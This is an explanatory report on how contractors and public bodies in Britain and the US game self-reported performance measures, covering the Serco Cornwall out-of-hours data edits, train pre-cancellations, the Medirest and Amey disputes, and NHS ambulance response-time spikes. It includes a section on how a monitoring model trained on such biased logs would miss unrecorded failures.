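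Independent inspections could help estimate how many faults operators' logs miss. Suppose an operator logs 240 faults on a group of wards in one month, and an independent inspector finds 50 faults there, including 30 that are in the log. The log then seems to include 60 per cent of faults, which suggests a true total of about 400. If the inspector mostly notices obvious faults that nurses would report anyway, the true total is higher. A separate list of waived deductions would show how much the authority chose not to deduct.

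A cheaper test is to compare trusts that monitor a lot with trusts that monitor little. If operators reported fewer failures at the trusts that monitor little, but inspectors found the wards there no cleaner, failures were probably going unreported. The auditors found no correlation between the resources a trust put into managing its contract and its satisfaction with the service. But satisfaction also depends on what the trust has noticed, so this finding doesn't show whether failures went unreported. A rise in recorded failures after an authority steps up its checks doesn't necessarily mean the service has got worse either, as Medirest's experience in 2009 showed.

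### Buildings at the end of the contract

When a PFI contract ends, the authority usually takes over the building and can see what condition it is in after decades of reported maintenance. In 2020 the National Audit Office surveyed authorities responsible for 107 English contracts that had ended or would end within seven years, and received 75 responses. Nine authorities had already taken over their buildings, and four of them were dissatisfied with the condition.

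Nine is a small number, and a building's poor condition doesn't prove that earlier reports were false. About a quarter of respondents said that their contract didn't specify how, or in what condition, the operator should return the building. Operators also have a strong incentive to skimp on maintenance in the last few years of a contract, when they can pay out any savings to investors and won't be responsible for the building much longer.

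Half of the survey's respondents kept no register of the equipment and other assets the operator maintained, 30 per cent didn't monitor yearly maintenance spending, and 55 per cent said they needed to know more about the condition of their assets. About 35 per cent lacked the access rights they needed to monitor the maintenance programme. Of those who had asked the operator for information, a fifth found it uncooperative, and some operators refused, saying the contract didn't require them to provide it. Many of these authorities couldn't have detected poor maintenance from the records, even if they had wanted to charge the operator for it.

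### Asylum accommodation

Self-reporting is also common outside PFI. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, pays Clearsprings, Serco and Mears to house asylum seekers under seven regional contracts, which it expects to cost £15.3 billion over ten years. The companies report ten measurements a month in each region, and results below target earn penalty points. The National Audit Office's *The Home Office’s asylum accommodation contracts* (2025) reports that the points from September 2021 to August 2024 averaged 2.7 per cent of the maximum, based on data the auditors had not checked.

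The companies reported a 100 per cent success rate for finding places in initial accommodation on time, in every region for all 36 months. This record may be genuine, because initial accommodation held only about 1,800 people. For longer-term housing, which held about 66,000, Clearsprings reported a success rate of 42 per cent in the South of England in October 2022. The companies do report some bad results, then, but these may be the ones that are hardest to hide, since the Home Office requests each placement and would presumably notice if none was offered.

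Migrant Help, which runs the asylum helpline under a separate contract, reported much worse results. Its points averaged 28 per cent of the maximum from 2022 to 2024. It never met its target for answering calls, even after the Home Office relaxed it from 90 per cent within one minute to 80 per cent within ten minutes. A phone system can log waiting times automatically, which leaves less room for judgement than reporting on the state of a bedroom.

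Some of the accommodation figures look odd. Clearsprings' success rate for finding longer-term housing in the South was exactly on its 98 per cent target in each of the first ten months. This could be a threshold effect, though rounding makes the figures look more alike than they were. The monthly figures for the share of people moved into that housing on time are stranger. In the South, the sequence 92, 97 and 100 per cent appeared three times in a row between September 2023 and May 2024. In Wales, the sequence 96, 100 and 100 per cent appeared six times in a row. Real journeys are very unlikely to repeat like that. The most likely explanation is that somebody copied one quarter's figures into the next, but the published data don't show who did it or whether it was deliberate.

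The records also show how a reported failure can go uncharged for a long time. For each area of the contract, such as longer-term housing, the most that the Home Office can deduct in a month is

12% × monthly payment for that area × (points ÷ 3,000)

For eleven months from September 2022, Clearsprings performed poorly enough in the South to receive the maximum points on two measures, 2,000 in total. The Home Office could have deducted up to 8 per cent of the payment for longer-term housing, but it made no deduction from the South contract until 2024–25, when it took £1.55 million. Deductions often lag behind performance, and the Home Office can waive them if the company shows mitigating circumstances. By March 2025, it had deducted £4 million across all seven contracts, which was less than 1 per cent of its spending and less than the reported failures allowed.

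The number of failures reported depends on who counts them. Some company reports left out failures that the company and the Home Office were still discussing. Others included failures but noted that the Home Office had agreed to waive the deductions for them. In the South, the two sides disagreed in some months about how serious a defect was, which determines how long the company has to fix it.

Parliament has since criticised the Home Office's oversight. The Home Affairs Committee's *The Home Office's management of asylum accommodation* (2025) found that the Home Office had applied no penalties for poor performance at asylum hotels, according to AGCC's *Migrant hotel blunders cost taxpayer billions, MPs warn*. But a later letter from the same committee, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *260616 Letter to the Minister for Border Security and Asylum* (2026), mentions penalties for every type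 of accommodation, including hotels, so either the Home Office had begun penalising poor performance at hotels by June 2026 or the earlier account was wrong. Parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, has also complained that poor data make it harder for MPs to assess the asylum system, as Civil Service World's *Asylum system lacks 'clear end-to-end leadership', MPs warn* reports.

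The Home Office says it now checks more. Beyond the Vote's *260703 Minister for Border Security and Asylum relating to Asylum Accommodation* (2026) summarises the minister's reply that stronger audits had recovered £74 million. That figure combines deductions for poor performance with the government's share of excess profits, so it doesn't show how many failures the companies had not reported. Inspectors also found 826 possible breaches in Clearsprings' longer-term housing and 787 in its initial and temporary accommodation, more than at the other two companies. The minister cautioned that these were unconfirmed and mostly minor, such as missing items on an inventory.

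These findings are closer to a back-check, but one cannot simply subtract the reported failures from them, because a defect counts against the KPI only if the company neither fixes it in time nor moves the residents out. An inspector who finds a broken boiler would have to learn when the company first knew about it and when the company repaired it, then look for the case in the company's report.

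### Ratings that authorities publish

The Procurement Act 2023 requires British authorities to set KPIs for most contracts above £5 million. The UK Government's *A Complete Guide to New Legislative Requirements under the Procurement Act 2023* (2026) explains that since 1 January 2026 they must also publish ratings of their contractors at least once a year and when the contract ends. This duty extends an earlier policy for central government but covers only contracts awarded under the Act, so it excludes the old PFI contracts.

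The authority rates the operator on the three KPIs that it considers most important when it publishes the notice. The possible ratings are "good", "approaching target", "requires improvement", "inadequate" and "other". The regulations describe these categories in words, without numerical boundaries, so two authorities may rate the same result differently. An authority could also stop rating a KPI on which the operator is doing badly if it can argue that another now matters more. The Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance key performance indicators* (2024) suggests using "other" when the authority has recorded no data for the period, so counting "other" as a middling result would treat missing data as performance.

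Authorities have only begun to publish ratings. Ward Hadaway's *First contract performance notice published*, a law firm's commentary, points out that the first notice concerned a contract for which publishing KPIs wasn't compulsory. One notice can't show whether authorities will rate operators frankly. Authorities now give the ratings, but they may still take the underlying figures from operators.

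The United States has much longer experience with official ratings. Federal agencies record them in the Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System and are supposed to consult them when awarding new contracts. *USAID enlists artificial intelligence to fix contractor evaluations* (Igoe, 2021) reports that since 2014 the number of "satisfactory" ratings had risen while "very good" and "exceptional" ratings had fallen. Stephanie Kostro, of a trade group for contractors, attributed the shift to paperwork. Officials have to justify any rating other than "satisfactory" in much more detail and may face a challenge.

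Kostro's group has an interest in higher ratings, and contractors might really have become worse. But besides bunching in the middle, which makes the best contractors hard to identify, ratings can also be too high to reveal the worst. In 2019 the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the government's foreign aid agency, reported that none of the contracts sampled had been rated below "satisfactory", and that the average was 4 out of 5. Good service can't explain these ratings, because one contract that achieved only 27 per cent of its expected results had an average rating of 5, and another that achieved 10 per cent had an average of 4.5.

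### Why these records would mislead a learned monitor

A monitor trained on such records, which developers might use because authorities already have years of them, could learn to miss the failures that operators left out. Suppose a developer labels photographs of 1,000 hospital rooms from the operator's log. Two hundred of the rooms are dirty, but the operator logged only 40. A model that learned the log perfectly would flag those 40 rooms and miss the other 160. If the developer tested it on new photographs labelled in the same way, it would seem to make no mistakes.

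The recorded failures are probably real, because an operator has little reason to invent a failure that costs it money. Unrecorded failures are the problem. If every dirty room had the same one-in-five chance of being logged, the model would still rank rooms in the right order, and the developer could correct its estimates by multiplying them by five. The developer would need independent checks of some rooms to know that the fraction was one fifth.

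But an operator's log is unlikely to miss failures at random. Suppose the day and night shifts each supply half of the photographs, and each half shows 100 dirty rooms. During the day, nurses and visitors complain, and the operator records 35 dirty rooms. At night it records 5. A model trained on this log would rate a room photographed at night as only a seventh as likely to be dirty. Multiplying its estimates by five, because the log records only 40 of the 200 dirty rooms, would put the share of dirty rooms at 35 per cent by day and 5 per cent at night, although the true share is 20 per cent on both shifts. An authority that used the model to decide where to send inspectors would send most of them during the day, and so would collect little evidence from the night shift to correct the error.

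The asylum records would cause further problems. If one company leaves out disputed failures and another includes them, a model may learn to identify the company from its style of building and score it higher or lower because of how it records failures. A measure that is 100 per cent everywhere gives a model no failures to learn from. If somebody copied figures from one quarter to the next, different months would have the same label regardless of what happened in them.

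A model trained on USAID's official ratings would learn to treat delivering a tenth of the promised results as nearly excellent, even though contractors don't write those ratings themselves. In 2021 the agency joined a pilot, led by the Department of Homeland Security, that used AI to make contractor evaluations more useful for awarding contracts. Such a tool could help officials find relevant past work among thousands of evaluations. The written comments might also be more useful to it than the scores, since one contractor complained to Igoe's outlet, Devex, that the comments often gave higher praise than the rating. Someone would still have to compare both with what the contractor delivered to find out which was right.

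## Case reports of operators and authorities gaming contract measures

The asylum housing figures look suspicious, but they don't show who did what. In a few other British cases, investigators, journalists or judges have worked out in detail how someone gamed a measure. One of the best documented concerns a telephone service for patients in Cornwall.

### Serco's out-of-hours doctors in Cornwall

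The outsourcing company Serco ran Cornwall's GP service at night and on weekends, when surgeries were closed. Its staff assessed callers by phone, then booked them into a clinic or sent a clinician by car. The contract ran for five years from October 2011 and was worth about £32 million. The National Audit Office's *Memorandum on the provision of the out-of-hours GP service in Cornwall* (2013) reconstructs what happened to the figures that Serco sent each month to the local primary care trust, which bought the service.

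National standards required a clinician to see emergency patients within one hour, urgent patients within two and everyone else within six. Serco's reports showed a result of 95 per cent or more as green, one from 90 to just under 95 as amber, and anything lower as red.

In 2012, whistleblowers told the trust and the press that staff were altering the data. In June, Serco had two specialists review all 107,000 interactions recorded since January, over about six weeks. They found 252 changes, about 0.2 per cent of the total, that were improper or unsupported by evidence. Two employees, acting independently, had made these changes.

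Fifty-two of the changes were to the original records in Adastra, the program in which staff logged each case. Some altered the recorded time at which a doctor reached a house, sometimes by only a few seconds. The other 200 were in the spreadsheets that Serco used for its reports. Most commonly, the two employees blamed the patient for a delay. Serco could legitimately adjust its figures when a patient wasn't at home when the doctor called, so a false excuse looked like a routine correction.

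A few edits could change a rating because some measures covered very few patients. With ten emergency patients in a month, a single late visit lowers the result by ten percentage points. On measures with more patients, a few edits were enough if the true result was close to the boundary between two ratings. The changes overstated seven of 152 ratings.

| Month (2012) | Measure | Cases | Reported (%) | After audit (%) | Rating should have been |
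|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Clinician calls back in time | 1,586 | 95.10 | 94.90 | Amber, not green |
| January | Emergency patients seen in time | 10 | 100 | 90 | Amber, not green |
| January | Urgent patients seen in time | 627 | 95.06 | 94.58 | Amber, not green |
| February | Emergency patients seen in time | 11 | 100 | 75 | Red, not green |
| March | Emergency patients seen in time | 15 | 100 | 93.75 | Amber, not green |
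| April | Urgent patients seen in time | 842 | 95.01 | 93.71 | Amber, not green |
| June | Urgent patients seen in time | 1,289 | 90.85 | 89.99 | Red, not amber |

The February and March percentages for emergencies don't correspond to whole numbers of patients, so the published counts may be slightly off. The percentages for urgent patients do. In April, clinicians saw 789 of 842 urgent patients in time, but Serco reported 800, the smallest number that meets the 95 per cent target. In January, the reported number, 596 of 627, was also the smallest that would pass. But in March, edits raised the count from 697 to 701 of 738, one patient short of the target. Either the two employees weren't always adjusting the count to just meet the target, or someone rounded 94.99 per cent to 95.

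At least one error made Serco's performance look worse than it was. For April, Serco reported that clinicians had returned 86.2 per cent of one class of calls in time, but the audited figure was 88.1 per cent. The difference was about 120 calls, far more than the 25 improper changes found for the month, so this was probably a separate mistake.

The number of improper changes rose to 59 in May and 83 in June. In May, Serco introduced NHS Pathways, a new system for assessing callers that the contract required. Calls took longer to handle and results got worse, leaving more failures to explain away.

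The edits earned Serco no extra money. The contract offered bonuses based on five indicators, but only one related to the national standards, and Serco hadn't received that bonus. Neither employee gained financially, and neither gave a reason when questioned. But Serco could eventually have lost the contract for repeated failure, and a manager may want a green rating for its own sake. In the worked example of checking, an operator that earns nothing per point has no reason to game the score. The example would fit the Cornish case only if the payment per point included non-financial rewards such as a superior's approval.

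The contract's indicators also specified when each clinic should be open. When Serco was short of staff, it moved clinicians from the cars used for home visits to clinics, for between 58 and 266 hours a month in 2012. It had no need to hide these moves. Some staff told the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, that patients at home needed help more than those who could travel. If they were right, the moves were output distortion and may have affected more patients than the 252 edits. The National Audit Office pointed out that taking cars off the road isn't necessarily unsafe if enough clinicians remain for everyone.

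An independent clinical review of the service, whose records had been falsified, found no evidence that it had been systematically unsafe, though it was often short-staffed. In a national survey that ended in April 2012, 68 per cent of Cornish patients rated their care good or very good, the 30th highest of 151 areas.

### Why staff noticed and auditors didn't

The trust had asked its internal auditors, RSM Tenon, in March 2012 to test whether Serco's figures were accurate. The auditors compared 80 cases with the records in Adastra, found one that had been changed for a reason Serco could explain, and concluded that the reports were correct.

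A sample of 80 was unlikely to find much. If an auditor had drawn 80 cases at random from the 107,000, the chance of missing all 252 improper changes would have been

(1 − 252 ÷ 107,000)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.83

The auditor would have needed to check about 1,270 cases for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the changes. RSM Tenon looked mainly at waiting times for appointments, where many of the changes were, so its chances were probably better. Even so, comparing the reports with Adastra couldn't reveal a false time in Adastra itself.

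A smaller check could have worked if it had focused on the cases where an edit was most useful. There were only 36 emergency appointments from January to March (10, 11 and 15 in successive months), and an auditor could have compared them all with the logs kept by the drivers who took doctors to patients' homes. Serco's own investigators used call recordings, Adastra's history of changes and the drivers' logs, which served as a kind of back-check although they had been kept for other reasons.

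The Care Quality Commission also noticed that a Serco manager reviewed every call recorded as a failure, in case the system had misclassified a success, but nobody reviewed the recorded successes. This can inflate the score even if every correction is honest. If 940 of 1,000 calls meet the target and the system misclassifies ten in each direction, the errors cancel out and the recorded score is still 94 per cent. Correcting only the ten false failures raises it to 95 per cent. The inspectors found no figures altered to improve the results, but in a small sample they found two calls wrongly recorded as successes.

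The trust already had some of the evidence, because Serco sent it two versions of the spreadsheets, one with the times from Adastra and one with the adjustments. Comparing them would have shown which cases Serco had excused, though not which excuses were false. In 2011, the trust had also failed to notice that Serco's figures for abandoned calls in past months changed slightly with each new report. A spreadsheet error caused those changes, but since the trust missed them, it was unlikely to notice a few altered times.

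People working in the service had a better chance of noticing false records. A driver knows roughly when the car arrived, and a colleague who remembers that a patient was waiting at home will recognise a false excuse. Auditors thought Serco's whistleblowing policy was broadly sound, but staff were afraid to use it. According to the BBC's *Serco out-of-hours GP service in Cornwall had 'bullying culture'*, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that Serco had searched employees' lockers to identify the whistleblowers. The committee judged their claims "substantially true" and called the trust "deeply ineffective" at managing the contract.

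The two employees left by agreement, and Serco offered to repay £85,000 in bonuses for 2012. It also began sending unadjusted data, with any excuses in separate notes, and a new working group with direct access to Adastra met every two weeks to check the figures. Serco told the National Audit Office that staff had probably made similar numbers of changes before January 2012, but it chose not to audit 2011, so the count of 252 covers only the six months examined.

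### Incident reports at Medway

An operator that reports violent incidents can leave one out altogether, whereas in Cornwall every case had left a record that someone could alter. In January 2016 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast undercover footage from Medway Secure Training Centre, a children's prison in Kent that the security company G4S ran for the government. The footage appeared to show staff mistreating children, and the programme alleged that staff under-reported some incidents because these could bring financial penalties. The government took over running the centre that July.

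An allegation like this is weaker evidence than an audit that compares individual records, but it describes a serious problem for any contract that fines an operator for violence. The staff who break up a fight usually also write the report, and the other witnesses are children in their custody. The fine is meant to make the centre safer, but it also means the operator loses money each time staff report violence honestly.

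### Trains cancelled the night before

British train companies could improve their cancellation figures without falsifying or omitting records, by withdrawing trains early. *Passenger rail performance*, a series of factsheets from the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, explains that the official score counts a full cancellation as one and a part cancellation as half. It measures these against the timetable for the day, which the industry finalises at 10 p.m. the evening before. If a company withdraws a train before then, the train is not in that timetable and does not count as cancelled. Railway staff call such trains "P-coded", for pre-cancelled.

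Suppose a company advertises 1,000 trains, withdraws 150 at nine the evening before for lack of drivers and cancels another 50 on the day. Its official cancellation rate is 50 out of 850, or 5.9 per cent, although a fifth of the advertised trains didn't run. If it had withdrawn the 150 trains at eleven, the rate would have been 20 per cent.

Helen Pidd of the *Guardian* obtained figures that included trains withdrawn the night before, and reported in *Train cancellation statistics reveal stark divide across country* that TransPennine Express, which runs trains in northern England and Scotland, had cancelled 20 per cent of its services in November 2022. The opposition's transport spokesperson called on the government to close the "loophole" and start taking contracts away from failing companies. A good official score could therefore be valuable to an operator even if no payment depended directly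 on it.

On 19 January 2023 the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, asked all train operators to support an end to leaving pre-cancelled trains out of the cancellation figures when the cause was a shortage of staff or trains. Until the practice ended, operators had to send it the number of these trains every four weeks for publication. Railnews' *ORR calls for full cancellation figures to be published* (2023) reports that TransPennine's cancellations for 5 February to 4 March rose from 7.2 per cent to 23.8 per cent once trains withdrawn for lack of crew were included. The Office of Rail and Road's *Pre-cancellation issues continue* counts 1,093 such trains withdrawn in full and 532 in part. Only eight of Britain's 24 operators reported leaving out trains in this way during the period.

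It is less clear that TransPennine was gaming the score. A company without enough drivers has to cancel some trains, and passengers would rather hear about it the evening before than on the platform. The regulator itself wanted a method that was more transparent and more convenient for passengers. A cluster of decisions to cancel shortly before ten o'clock would be better evidence of gaming, particularly if managers had known about the shortage since the morning.

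Publishing the numbers did not end the practice. Between 15 October and 11 November 2023, the Office of Rail and Road recorded 2,085 trains that another company, Northern, had withdrawn in full for lack of crew. TransPennine's count had fallen to 122, but the government had taken over the company that May, so publicity may not have caused the fall. The government had also owned Northern since 2020, which suggests that publicly owned operators can use a definition like this one too.

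Better sensors would not have helped, because the official score omits the trains withdrawn at nine o'clock, however accurately trackside equipment logs the remaining ones. The regulator publishes these pre-cancellations beside the official score. To include them in the score, it would have to compare the trains that ran with a timetable fixed before the operator knew which crews were missing.

### Mid Essex and the £84,450 mousse

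Authorities can game a measure too, by inflating the number of failures. The Mid Essex trust claimed far more from its caterer, Medirest, than the failures could justify. Its January 2009 claim was for more than half the total fee for the six months it covered. Cranston's judgment shows how the figures grew so large.

The trust charged Medirest £46,320 for the out-of-date ketchup. This was made up of 1,544 deductions of £30, which kept accruing until Medirest proved that it had corrected a major failure. The trust counted the deductions from the expiry date in May, although nobody knew when the sachets had reached the ward kitchen and Medirest didn't use that brand. It also charged £84,450 for a chocolate mousse one day past its date, although staff had removed it immediately, and £96,060 for bagels that belonged to patients or hospital staff. It charged a further £94,830 because a refrigerator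 showed no temperature while it was being defrosted.

In September 2009, after taking legal advice, the trust revised its figures and reduced the charges for the ketchup and the mousse to a single £30 deduction each. Its total fell from more than £700,000 to £191,621, which one of its managers accepted in effect was still too high. Medirest had offered £150,000 to settle in August, but the trust had turned it down.

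The evidence suggests that the trust's motive was financial. A trust manager asked Medirest, in roughly these words, how much it wanted to pay to keep the contract. The trust's commercial director, Aitchison, said at a meeting that Medirest belonged to a large company that could afford the deductions. He also expected Medirest to pay rather than risk publicity that might lose it other public contracts. In court he said he had wanted to start a debate. The trust withheld £243,876 from two invoices, but repaid it when Medirest gave formal notice of a breach.

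*Service levels*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, describes the case as an "ambush", in which the trust used minor failures to end the contract and appoint another caterer. But Aitchison said in evidence that he hadn't intended his first termination notice to end the contract, and had issued it because Medirest refused to make further payments. The notice may have been a bargaining tactic, which would explain why the trust kept negotiating afterwards.

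Medirest was also at fault. By its own count it had 18,822 failure points by the end of January 2009, and it accepted that it had passed the contract's limit of 1,400. That month it left out two of the six pages when it gave the trust a safety inspector's report. Those pages listed food safety requirements, some of which needed immediate action. By then, however, its monitoring had improved and council inspectors had found good standards of hygiene.

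The Court of Appeal ruled for the trust in 2013, but it did not find that a mousse justified a deduction of £84,450. According to The In-House Lawyer's *A healthy attitude*, judges imply a term against arbitrary or irrational decisions where a contract lets one side choose among several answers. The court did not imply one here because the contract specified exactly how many points and how much money each failure carried, and the trust could decide only whether to claim them. Building Law Monthly's *The meaning of good faith and material breach* reports that the court also read the duty of good faith narrowly, limiting it to passing on information efficiently and letting the trust and other beneficiaries get the full benefit of the contract.

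An operator under such a contract therefore has to show that an inflated claim is miscalculated, which is easier if it has kept good records of when it fixed each fault. Where a contract sets only a maximum number of points for a failure, the authority has to judge how many to award. Clifford Chance's *Addressing Abuse of Contractual Powers* (2015) describes a dispute between Portsmouth City Council and Ensign, which maintained the council's roads. The council wanted to award the maximum for every failure, whatever the circumstances. The court held that the figures were maximums and not fixed tariffs, so the council had to decide how many points each failure deserved.

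### The roads missing from Birmingham's database

Birmingham's dispute with its road contractor concerned a list of roads. In May 2010 the city council signed a 25-year PFI contract of about 5,190 pages with Amey Birmingham Highways. Amey had five years to bring the road network up to standard, in ten milestones. According to the High Court's *Birmingham City Council v Amey Birmingham Highways Ltd* (2018), the contract multiplied the basic payment by a factor that started at 0.6 and rose by 0.04 with each milestone, so Amey would receive the full amount after the tenth. Milestones six to nine would raise the factor from 0.80 to 0.96, increasing the payment by a fifth.

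An independent certifier decided whether Amey had reached each milestone, using scores from a computer model of the roads' condition. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Amey Birmingham Highways Ltd v Birmingham City Council* (2018), the model relied on a database of six tables, two of which listed the roads, pavements, kerbs and verges, with their locations and sizes. Not all of these had been measured before the contract began, so both sides knew that about 60 per cent of the details in the inventory came from national averages.

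For three and a half years this caused no trouble, because Amey worked from updated measurements. In February 2014, the council's contract manager, Clive Betts, noticed that Amey was leaving some stretches of road and pavement unrepaired. One photograph showed a cul-de-sac with new tarmac up to a line and the old surface beyond it. Amey explained that it had to repair only what was in the original two tables. It was still updating the other four, including the one for road condition.

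Suppose the database lists a pavement as 80 metres long, based on the national average, when it is really 120 metres. Under Amey's reading of the contract, the company could repair 80 metres, and the model would score the whole pavement as sound from accurate measurements of those 80 metres. To get the other 40 metres repaired, the council would have to issue a formal change to the contract and pay extra.

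The certifier wasn't in a position to stop this. The procedure had him check a 5 per cent sample of new survey data and confirm that the model contained the latest information. Checking a sample from the operator's own list can show whether the entries are accurate, but not whether any pavements are missing. He knew about the dispute and thought it wasn't his job to resolve it, so he certified milestones six to nine. He drafted a note for the ninth certificate warning that the numbers might change, but left it out because the two sides still hoped to settle.

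An adjudicator sided with the council in July 2015, but a High Court judge sided with Amey a year later. In February 2018 the Court of Appeal unanimously restored the adjudicator's decision. Lord Justice Jackson, who had also sat on the Mid Essex appeal, relied mainly on a clause requiring Amey to keep the database up to date at all times. He found seven other signs in the contract that this duty covered the whole database. Amey had also accepted that it had to update four of the tables, and nothing in the contract justified treating the other two differently. The court set aside the four certificates for "manifest error".

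Jackson saw some merit in one of Amey's eleven arguments, that the contract required less of the database at the end of the 25 years than one would expect if Amey had to keep all of it current. Nobody alleged fraud, and a High Court judge had agreed with Amey's reading, so the company did not clearly ignore its obligations. But the timing counts against Amey. Jackson wrote that things went wrong only when it "thought up an ingenious new interpretation of the contract", which would reduce its workload or, if the council issued changes, increase its profit. He added that neither side in a long contract should exploit its oddities for gain.

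While Amey was winning in court, it had demanded the money the council was withholding and warned that non-payment would count as a default, which could ultimately have ended the contract. The council paid about £20.6 million under protest. After the appeal Amey refused to return it, and was ordered in a second adjudication to repay more than £54 million in all. In October 2018 the High Court gave judgment for that sum. Enforcing the council's view of which pavements existed had taken more than four years, two adjudications and three court hearings.

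### Cases that nobody reports

Each of these cases became public because staff spoke to the press, a journalist obtained unpublished figures, a contract manager looked at a street, or the two sides ended up in court. The monthly reports did not reveal any of them. Most disputes never reach court. The first Birmingham adjudication became public because Amey challenged it, but when an operator quietly repays a disputed sum, there is no judgment to consult.

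Public cases can't show how common gaming is, because they contain no information about what share of gaming comes to light. Suppose that 20 contracts have produced a public case. If half of all gaming comes to light, about 40 contracts were affected, but if one case in fifty does, about 1,000 were. Counting cases over time doesn't help much either, because a rise might come from more gaming, better protection for whistleblowers or a newspaper's interest in the subject.

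The known cases are probably also atypical of gaming as a whole. The Cornish edits left traces in a computer system and required colleagues to keep quiet, whereas a maintenance firm that neglects unmeasured work doesn't have to falsify any records, and there may be no witness who thinks anything is wrong. Disputes are more likely to reach court when the sums are large and the relationship is bad, since few authorities would go to the Court of Appeal over a KPI worth £5.

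To estimate how often gaming happens, researchers need records from many providers, chosen regardless of complaints. Ambulance services, for example, log a response time for every emergency call.

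## Statistical studies of hospital and ambulance targets

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has such records because, from 2000, the government held hospitals and ambulance services nationwide to the same targets. Researchers have used the records to look for gaming and to find out whether the targets benefited patients. Most of these providers were NHS trusts, which are public bodies with no investors to pay. Their managers risked losing their jobs and reputations, but a contractor also risks losing profits, so the findings may not fully apply to outsourced services. However, the trusts' own staff recorded most of the performance results, as an operator's staff do under self-monitoring.

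### Stars and dismissals

From 2001 to 2005, each English hospital trust received a yearly rating of zero to three stars, and ambulance trusts joined the system in 2002. The rating depended on a few key targets, mostly for waiting times, and a longer list of lesser indicators. Trusts with three stars won more freedom from central control. A trust that failed the key targets got no stars, and its chief executive might lose their job. In the first year, the health secretary called the 12 hospitals without a star the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their posts. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, describe one such hospital where nurses wanted changing rooms because strangers accosted them in the street when they were in uniform.

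The reported results improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in April to June 2004. By March 2003, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10 per cent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. Only England had star ratings.

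Bevan and Hood argued that governing by targets rests on two assumptions: that the measured part of a service can stand for the whole, and that gaming stays rare. If either is wrong, good figures are hard to interpret. For example, if a hospital reports moving 98 per cent of emergency patients through within four hours, the government cannot tell from that figure whether the hospital did everything well, neglected unmeasured work, met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or missed the target and altered the figures.

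One large hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours of entry. Auditors found that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Other auditors made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 and found errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

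Three out of 41 is 7 per cent. A separate investigation found altered response times at about a third of ambulance trusts. Bevan and Hood concluded that a significant minority of organisations gamed their targets. The two figures rest on different measures and standards of proof, so they can't be treated as a range for gaming in general.

Patient surveys provide a rough check on the four-hour figures. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of patients left the emergency department within four hours, but only 77 per cent of surveyed patients said they had. People misjudge how long they waited, so gaming doesn't explain the whole gap. The survey figure had been 69 per cent two years earlier, which suggests that waits did get shorter.

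No one checked the trusts' data systematically, a gap that Bevan and Hood call the "audit hole". They suspected that the government had little desire for an audit. Ministers had promised shorter waits, and an audit could only make the reported improvement look smaller.

### The spike at eight minutes

Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected the NHS at the time, found that staff at one service had "corrected" response times from just over eight minutes to just under. It then examined the data from every English ambulance trust.

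Response times depend on distance, traffic and how many ambulances are free, none of which changes abruptly at eight minutes. The number of calls at each response time should therefore fall as the times get longer, unevenly but without a sudden jump. In about a third of trusts, the graph of these numbers had an odd break around eight minutes. In the most extreme case, the number of calls rose sharply at eight minutes and fell sharply immediately afterwards.

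To decide whether a break was too large to be chance, the inspectors fitted a line to the number of calls with response times from 7:01 to 8:00, extended it to 9:00, and compared its prediction with the calls the trust had recorded. For example, if a trust recorded 60 calls in the first ten seconds of the fitted minute, then 58, 56, 54, 52 and 50 in the ten-second periods that followed, the line would predict 258 calls for the next minute. If the trust recorded only 180, it would be 78 short. The inspectors then checked whether the recorded count fell outside a 95 per cent prediction interval, the range that would contain the count 95 times in 100 if the trend continued. The count fell outside this range in most of the trusts with a significant break.

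Real data are messier than this example. Staff who alter a late time will probably enter one just under eight minutes, which adds calls to the minute that the inspectors used in fitting the line. The test is therefore better for identifying suspicious trusts than for counting altered calls.

The shape of the graph can also show that a trust wasn't gaming its response times. One service had a spike at every whole minute because its staff often entered times by hand and rounded them, which is bad record-keeping but not gaming. A spike only at eight minutes is harder to explain innocently, because crews do hurry but can rarely time an arrival to within a few seconds.

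The inspectors estimated that even the most extreme alterations improved a trust's result by at most 6 per cent, while results had risen by up to 20 per cent since 1999. Hamblin, who carried out the analysis, and Bevan concluded that most of the improvement was real.

The 6 per cent limit applies only to altered times, but a trust can also reclassify late calls as less urgent. A trust that reaches 700 of 1,000 category A calls in time scores 70 per cent. If it then moves 67 of the late calls to another category, its score becomes 700 out of 933, or just over 75 per cent. The graph would show fewer calls after eight minutes but no spike before it, and if staff chose calls that had taken twelve or fifteen minutes, there might be no break at eight minutes.

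Ambulance trusts could easily game the target through how they classified calls, because each decided locally what counted as category A. The share of emergency calls in that category ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms chose the category according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time. Inspectors found hard evidence of this only once, but misclassifying a call leaves much less evidence than recording a false response time.

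Small-scale gaming also will not show up on a graph. Serco's employees altered 52 original records in Cornwall, which was far too few to produce a visible spike, but edits on that scale could still change a monthly rating.

The spikes continued after they were found. In 2006, after whistleblowers at one trust came forward, the Department of Health reported that six of the 31 ambulance trusts had failed to record response times accurately. In Wiltshire, control-room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The inspectors had named Wiltshire among the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and its leadership had changed at least twice since.

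### One ambulance target in four countries

All four countries of the United Kingdom adopted the eight-minute target, but only England made it part of a public ranking. Bevan and Hamblin treated this as a natural experiment, using a policy difference that researchers hadn't arranged in place of a controlled trial.

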